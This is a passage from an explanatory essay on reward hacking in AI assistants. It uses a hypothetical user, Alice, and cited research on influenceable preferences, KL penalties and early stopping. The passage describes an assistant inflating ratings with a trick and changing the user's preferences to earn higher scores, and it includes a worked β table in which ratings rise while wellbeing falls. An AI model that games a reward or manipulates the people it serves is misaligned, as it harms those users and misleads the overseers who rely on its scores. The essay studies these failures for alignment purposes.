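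Removing the incentive to influence something doesn't stop the influence. When Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate in a simulated recommendation system, the preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Similarly, Alice's assistant would no longer gain by raising D, but D could still rise as a side effect of its plans. Any D she has under the default would also remain.

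### When the assistant changes Alice

Suppose the developer removes all of D. The assistant can then raise its score only by raising E, but it could do that by changing Alice, for example by gradually lowering her expectations until any quiet evening delights her. Her high ratings would be accurate, but she might have hated the idea when she installed the assistant.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people whose preferences, beliefs and emotions a system can influence. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He values the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he values each further step at +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his evaluations, each made at the time of the step, will convert him.

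Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | The system makes the person easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Only the influenced person's opinion counts |
| Initial | The person at the start | Old wishes become fixed, even if pursuing them makes the person unhappy |
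| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them develop further, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed on how they change | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays at once and its costs come later |
| Privileged | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
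| ParetoUD | Every version, all of which must find the result at least as good as having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They conclude that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and use invented values, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Better measurement wouldn't solve the problem, because the objectives fail even when the system is assumed to know exactly how each version of a person evaluates everything.

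A developer who cares only about how people feel might accept the real-time objective and reply that Alice is better off if she enjoys quiet evenings. That seems right in some cases, since people go to therapy partly to change how they react to things. But someone who thinks welfare means getting what you want has to decide whether to count the old Alice's wants or the new Alice's. None of these objectives removes the errors in her reports, because they concern which feelings and judgements to aim for once somebody knows them.

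### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If a developer can't remove D, it may be possible to stop before D does much harm. The usual method starts with a reference system whose behaviour people have already tried and rated. Training then maximises

average score − β × (distance from the reference system)

where the distance is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. A larger β keeps the system closer to what it did before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as enough movement to improve behaviour without pushing the proxy outside the range where it is reliable.

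The solution has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain why the penalty can fail:

new probability of a plan ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

If two plans were equally likely before, the one with the higher score becomes more likely than the other. When D has put them in the wrong order, a larger β makes the mistake smaller but never corrects the order.

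The earlier example shows both the benefit and the drawback. In that example, E follows a bell curve, and one plan in a thousand includes a trick that adds 10 to Alice's rating. Suppose those are the reference assistant's plans, and that the trick now also lowers E by 3.

| β | Share of plans with the trick | Average rating | Average E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
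| 1 | 52% | 4.7 | −0.57 |

At β = 5, the assistant hardly uses the trick but helps Alice only a little. At β = 2 it helps her more, but at β = 1 it makes her feel worse while her ratings rise sharply. A developer who sees only the ratings would choose β = 1.

Research on real systems finds a similar trade-off. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which also concerns image generation, a KL penalty reduces over-optimisation but can slow improvement in both the proxy and true performance, and stopping early can leave a system undertrained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid these problems by steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference, since the proxy is more likely to be accurate there. It would be hard to test whether this holds for feelings.

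*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without fixing the proxy. Some recent large training runs on reasoning tasks have succeeded without the penalty, but they used rules to check the answers, and no rule can check how Alice felt.

A limit on optimisation restricts how much D the assistant can add to Alice's ratings, but removes none of the D that was already there. A direct ban can work better against a trick the developer already knows about. For example, the developer could forbid the assistant from sending Alice anything in the hour before she gives her rating.

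Because the model may find tricks nobody has thought of, the developer has to decide when to stop training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true performance may start to fall while the proxy is still rising, so the decision needs a separate, protected source of evidence. Alice's developer could use private interviews for this, as long as they never enter the training data, and stop if her ratings keep rising while her interview answers don't improve. The interviews would still miss any D that they share with her ratings.
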